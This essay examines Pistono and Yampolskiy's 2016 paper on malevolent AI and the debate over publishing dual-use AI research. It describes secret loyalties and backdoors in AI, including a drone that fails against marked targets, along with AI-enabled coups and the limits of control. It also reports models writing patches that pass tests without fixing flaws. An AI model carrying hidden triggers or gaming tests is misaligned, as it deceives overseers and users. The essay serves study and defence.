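Pistono and Yampolskiy wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had published anything on how to design a malevolent machine. In their conclusion they claimed more broadly that the scientific literature had not addressed intentional malice in design. That was an overstatement, because their introduction quotes a 2012 article in which Yampolskiy warned about malicious software with real intelligence.

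Yampolskiy took the phrase "artificial evil" from a 2001 article by the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who proposed it as a third category beside the evil that people do and natural evil. Their article made a point about ethics and did not explain how somebody might build a hostile machine, so it does not contradict the narrower claim of neglect.

Attention grew quickly, but mostly to misuse. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, still called intentional misuse "often overlooked". Yampolskiy was one of the nine authors, and the paper repeats the list of eleven actors. Its main real example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversation. Users soon taught it to make offensive statements, and Microsoft withdrew it after 16 hours. In 2018, Miles Brundage and colleagues published a report on malicious uses of AI. In February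 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe described the division of AI risks into misuse and accidents as a prevailing approach. In 2025, Google DeepMind used a similar scheme with four categories: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks.

Researchers have also run experiments on misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite two from 2024 that tested whether access to a language model helped people plan a biological attack. Neither found a significant difference from internet access alone, although by 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI were reporting evidence that newer models gave more help. These studies are about people misusing general-purpose models, so they provide little evidence about AI built to be malevolent.

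Research on that narrower subject now exists, largely under the name of secret loyalties. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar warned that a small group could use AI to seize power. Leaders might make an AI workforce loyal only to them, or someone might give AI systems a hidden loyalty that is hard to detect. Both would be malevolent AI in the narrow sense if the purpose was a coup. They also worry about a few people gaining exclusive access to very capable AI, which is closer to misuse. They call the whole risk "comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected", so researchers were still complaining of neglect nine years after Pistono and Yampolskiy did.

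The report *AI Integrity* (2026) covers defenses against such loyalties and against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a system behaves. One example is a military drone that works normally in tests but fails to attack targets carrying an enemy's secret marker. The report rates insider threats as moderately likely. Yampolskiy's pathway a includes inside saboteurs, and the report adds executives of leading AI companies, who might feel tempted or pressured to make a very powerful system loyal to themselves.

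### Yampolskiy's ranking after he gave up on control

Yampolskiy has since become better known for the bleaker claim that nobody will be able to control a superintelligence. He set it out at length in his 2024 book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*. He already held much of this view in 2016, when he and Spellchecker wrote that every security system eventually fails, and that a single failure of a superintelligent system could be an unrecoverable catastrophe. In the same paper they repeated that AI made malevolent on purpose is the most dangerous type.

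The two views are hard to combine. If nobody can control a superintelligence, a malevolent designer can't either, and a well-meaning project could end just as badly as a hostile one. The designer's intentions would then matter most for weaker systems that people can still direct, but Yampolskiy fears superintelligence more.

Yampolskiy's emphasis may have shifted by 2021. In his paper from that year, he lists malevolent design last among the pathways to dangerous AI, after mistakes in design, training data and value alignment, and says it is the danger sceptics will find hardest to deny. This claim is easier to defend than his original ranking because it doesn't require malevolent design to be the greatest danger.

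## Whether to publish how malevolent AI could be made

A paper on how to create malevolent AI could help people prevent it or help somebody build it. Pistono and Yampolskiy expected theirs to help with prevention. They argue that computer security researchers publish attacks as well as defences, and that this exchange keeps the field "well-balanced". In their view, AI safety researchers had published only defences, in hundreds of papers about making machines safe. In his article for The Conversation, Yampolskiy added that the work would give researchers a chance to develop safeguards by letting them profile likely perpetrators and anticipate their attacks.

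### The limits they set

They left out any design details that would be "useful to malefactors, not obvious, and not quickly fixable". Read literally, this rule excludes a detail only if it meets all three conditions, so they could still have published one that was useful to criminals and not obvious if it could be fixed quickly.

At the end of the paper, they ask other researchers to keep looking for specific problems that could lead to malevolent AI, and to publish solutions before releasing the "problematic source code". This is stricter than their own rule, because a problem with no solution would have to stay private indefinitely.

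### What the paper contains

The limits were easy to keep, because the paper contains no technical design, code or experiment. Pistono and Yampolskiy point out that anyone could turn much of the existing safety advice into harmful advice by reversing it. They then list some general practices that make AI dangerous, such as releasing a system without testing it or putting it in charge of critical infrastructure. Although the paper is about intentional malice, they describe these practices as mistakes by ill-informed designers rather than malevolent ones.

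Pistono and Yampolskiy discuss at length two conditions that would help someone create a malevolent AI, secrecy and a lack of oversight by qualified experts. They favour a board of AI experts that would review research proposals and judge which ones might lead to artificial general intelligence. They doubt that a board could stop an uncontrolled system, but think it could slow one down. A group that wanted a malevolent AI would therefore prefer that no such board existed.

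The rest is speculation about what a very capable malevolent AI might do. It could put people out of work, dominate industries, destabilise governments and sway legislators. Pistono and Yampolskiy expect it to use military force only as a last resort, since force is hard to hide. They do not explain how anyone would build such a system.

### Closed and open source code

Because they are concerned about secrecy, Pistono and Yampolskiy criticize closed source software, whose owners keep the code private. They say it is less secure than open software and cite Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if attackers know how it works. They also say closed code would let a malevolent group work almost unseen, protected by trade secrecy or "national security". They call the existence of non-free software unethical, though they admit that a worldwide ban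 is extremely unlikely.

The first point is about accidental flaws, which outside readers can find. Openness does little against malice, because a hostile group can keep its code private even if everyone else publishes theirs. It would expose such a group only if publishing code became so common, or were so strictly enforced, that a secret project stood out.

Pistono and Yampolskiy also admit that open code could help people with little technical skill turn a safe AI into a malevolent one, and that they don't know how to prevent this. They still lean towards openness, since more people have historically worked on fixing software than on attacking it. But the number of fixers matters less here than it does for ordinary bugs, because repairs to the public version of an AI don't affect a copy that somebody has already altered.

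OpenAI had recently started as a non-profit with more than $1 billion in pledges. Pistono and Yampolskiy called it "a promising step in the right direction", particularly if it also worked on preventing early attacks by malevolent AI, but said it was too early to tell. In February 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews.

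Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe the argument that followed. OpenAI called its staged release of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Its critics also drew on computer security to argue for releasing everything. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of the model to show that withholding it was futile.

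### Flaws without a patch

Shevlane and Dafoe think AI researchers have relied too heavily on the comparison with computer security. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates distribute it. Without a workable fix, publishing is more likely to help attackers. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks with a system that had no master key.

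People who misuse AI often exploit social habits, which can be even harder to change than locks. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The trick worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit too useful to give up. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, but they consider only security, not the other benefits of open science.

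One of their examples is close to what Pistono and Yampolskiy had in mind. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes disinformation, to help people defend against it. Grover was useful for detecting machine-written articles. But when the team used the Grover-based detector to filter the model's output, the articles that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same filtering.

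A paper can also be risky without containing anything an attacker could build. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) distinguishes several ways true information can cause harm. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, since a capable developer may work out the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing to something already public, because adversaries have countless ways to do harm and a warning about the worst ones saves them from having to search.

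Pistono and Yampolskiy's rule deals well with data hazards, but it allows them to publish anything obvious, and an obvious idea can still be an attention hazard. They cite Bostrom's paper but do not apply its idea of attention hazards to their own. Bostrom does not recommend silence, though. He warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can make it look more valuable, and he hopes, but does not claim to have shown, that studying risks reduces them on balance.

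### Whether such a general paper helps anyone

The paper seems too vague to be dangerous. Most of the actors it lists, such as armies and criminals, already know that secrecy is useful. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it themselves. Hardly anyone fits that description here, because the paper contains almost nothing to apply. I would be surprised if it had brought anybody closer to building a malevolent AI.

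The paper is vague and offers no code or practical tools, which makes it harder for defenders as well as attackers to apply. A defender would learn from it to watch for secret AI projects that avoid outside review. Plenty of commercial and military laboratories with ordinary aims fit that description, so this warning sign would produce many false alarms.

The paper probably helped most by drawing attention to malevolent AI design, though its main risk also comes from that attention. Shevlane and Dafoe count warning people about a problem as a real benefit if defenders were not already aware of it, and few researchers were writing about malevolent design in 2016.

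Pistono and Yampolskiy's paper describes attackers but has no comparable team of defenders. A workshop at Arizona State University soon afterwards included both, which brought it closer to the exchange that security researchers have. According to the University of Michigan's *AI: What could possibly go wrong?* (2017), some 40 scientists, security experts and policy specialists split into attackers and defenders and played out AI disasters, including a scheme to manipulate the stock market.

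### The press in 2016

MIT Technology Review soon covered the paper, using its subtitle, *How to Create a Malevolent Artificial Intelligence*, as the headline but dropping the words "Unethical Research". A reader of that headline would expect instructions, which the paper does not give. The article was more careful and focused on the conditions in which such an AI might emerge. It also described computer security as more cautious than the paper does, with experts sharing flaws within their community "but not beyond" until they have fixed them.

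SiliconANGLE's headline, *New research paper explains how to create a malevolent AI* (2016), has the same fault, although the article treats the paper as a list of warning signs. The most accurate headline is Popular Science's *Researchers Try To Preemptively Imagine The Worst Things A.I. Could Do*, but its article is less accurate. It concludes that a malevolent AI could do nothing worse than people had already done or threatened, whereas Pistono and Yampolskiy's list of harms includes compulsory brain implants for mind control and the destruction of a large part of the solar system.

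The World Economic Forum reprinted Yampolskiy's article from The Conversation under a false headline, *These researchers are deliberately designing a malevolent AI machine*. The article describes no such machine. Its original headline was about "fighting" malevolent AI, and Yampolskiy compared himself to a medical researcher who studies disease to stop it. He invited some of the confusion by writing that he and Pistono explored "in depth" how somebody could construct a malevolent AI. The medical comparison also does little to support the case for openness, since researchers who work on dangerous pathogens are often more secretive than those who look for software flaws.

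Pistono promoted the paper himself. He posted all of it on Steem, a social network that stores posts on a blockchain, where they are hard to withdraw, and announced a question session for 6 June on a Reddit forum about the future. One reader replied, "Shh, don't give it any ideas!", and then noticed that the paper was already on the blockchain. The reply was a joke, but it fits Bostrom's worry about attention.

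### Finding and fixing software flaws in 2026

Pistono and Yampolskiy's analogy assumes that defenders can keep up once they know about an attack. That assumption should be safest in computer security itself, where recent events have tested it. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. About 50 initial partners could use it to look for flaws in their own software, according to Davison's *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (2026). This gave defenders a head start, which is close to what Pistono and Yampolskiy had asked for when they wanted solutions to come before problems.

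Anthropic also searched open-source software for flaws and reported them to the people who maintain it. Those who find a new flaw usually keep it private for 90 days or until a patch is available, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws*. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) quoted the company's figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives later ones.

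| Date | Flaws reported to maintainers | Patched | Share patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The share patched doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, cites a bleaker count from the security company VulnCheck, with 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the counts differ because Anthropic's 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, while VulnCheck counted only those with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that neither count includes flaws that partners quietly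 fixed in their own products. Even by Anthropic's higher count, most of the reported flaws remained unpatched.

People can't handle reports of possible flaws as fast as the flaws are found. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. Many reports also waste maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 from Anthropic, and 19 of the first 34 he analysed were not vulnerabilities. Because so many reports arrive from all sources, curl now accepts those of low and medium severity only in public, so these flaws are no longer kept private while a fix is prepared.

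AI may eventually speed up the fixing of software flaws too. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious flaws and found that the models seldom fixed them completely. The models often closed only some of the routes an attacker could use, or wrote code that passed the tests without removing the cause, though newer models may do better.

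The backlog has not yet led to many known attacks. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) lists 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and attackers had exploited two of them. This could mean private reporting works, or that most of the flaws were of little use to attackers.
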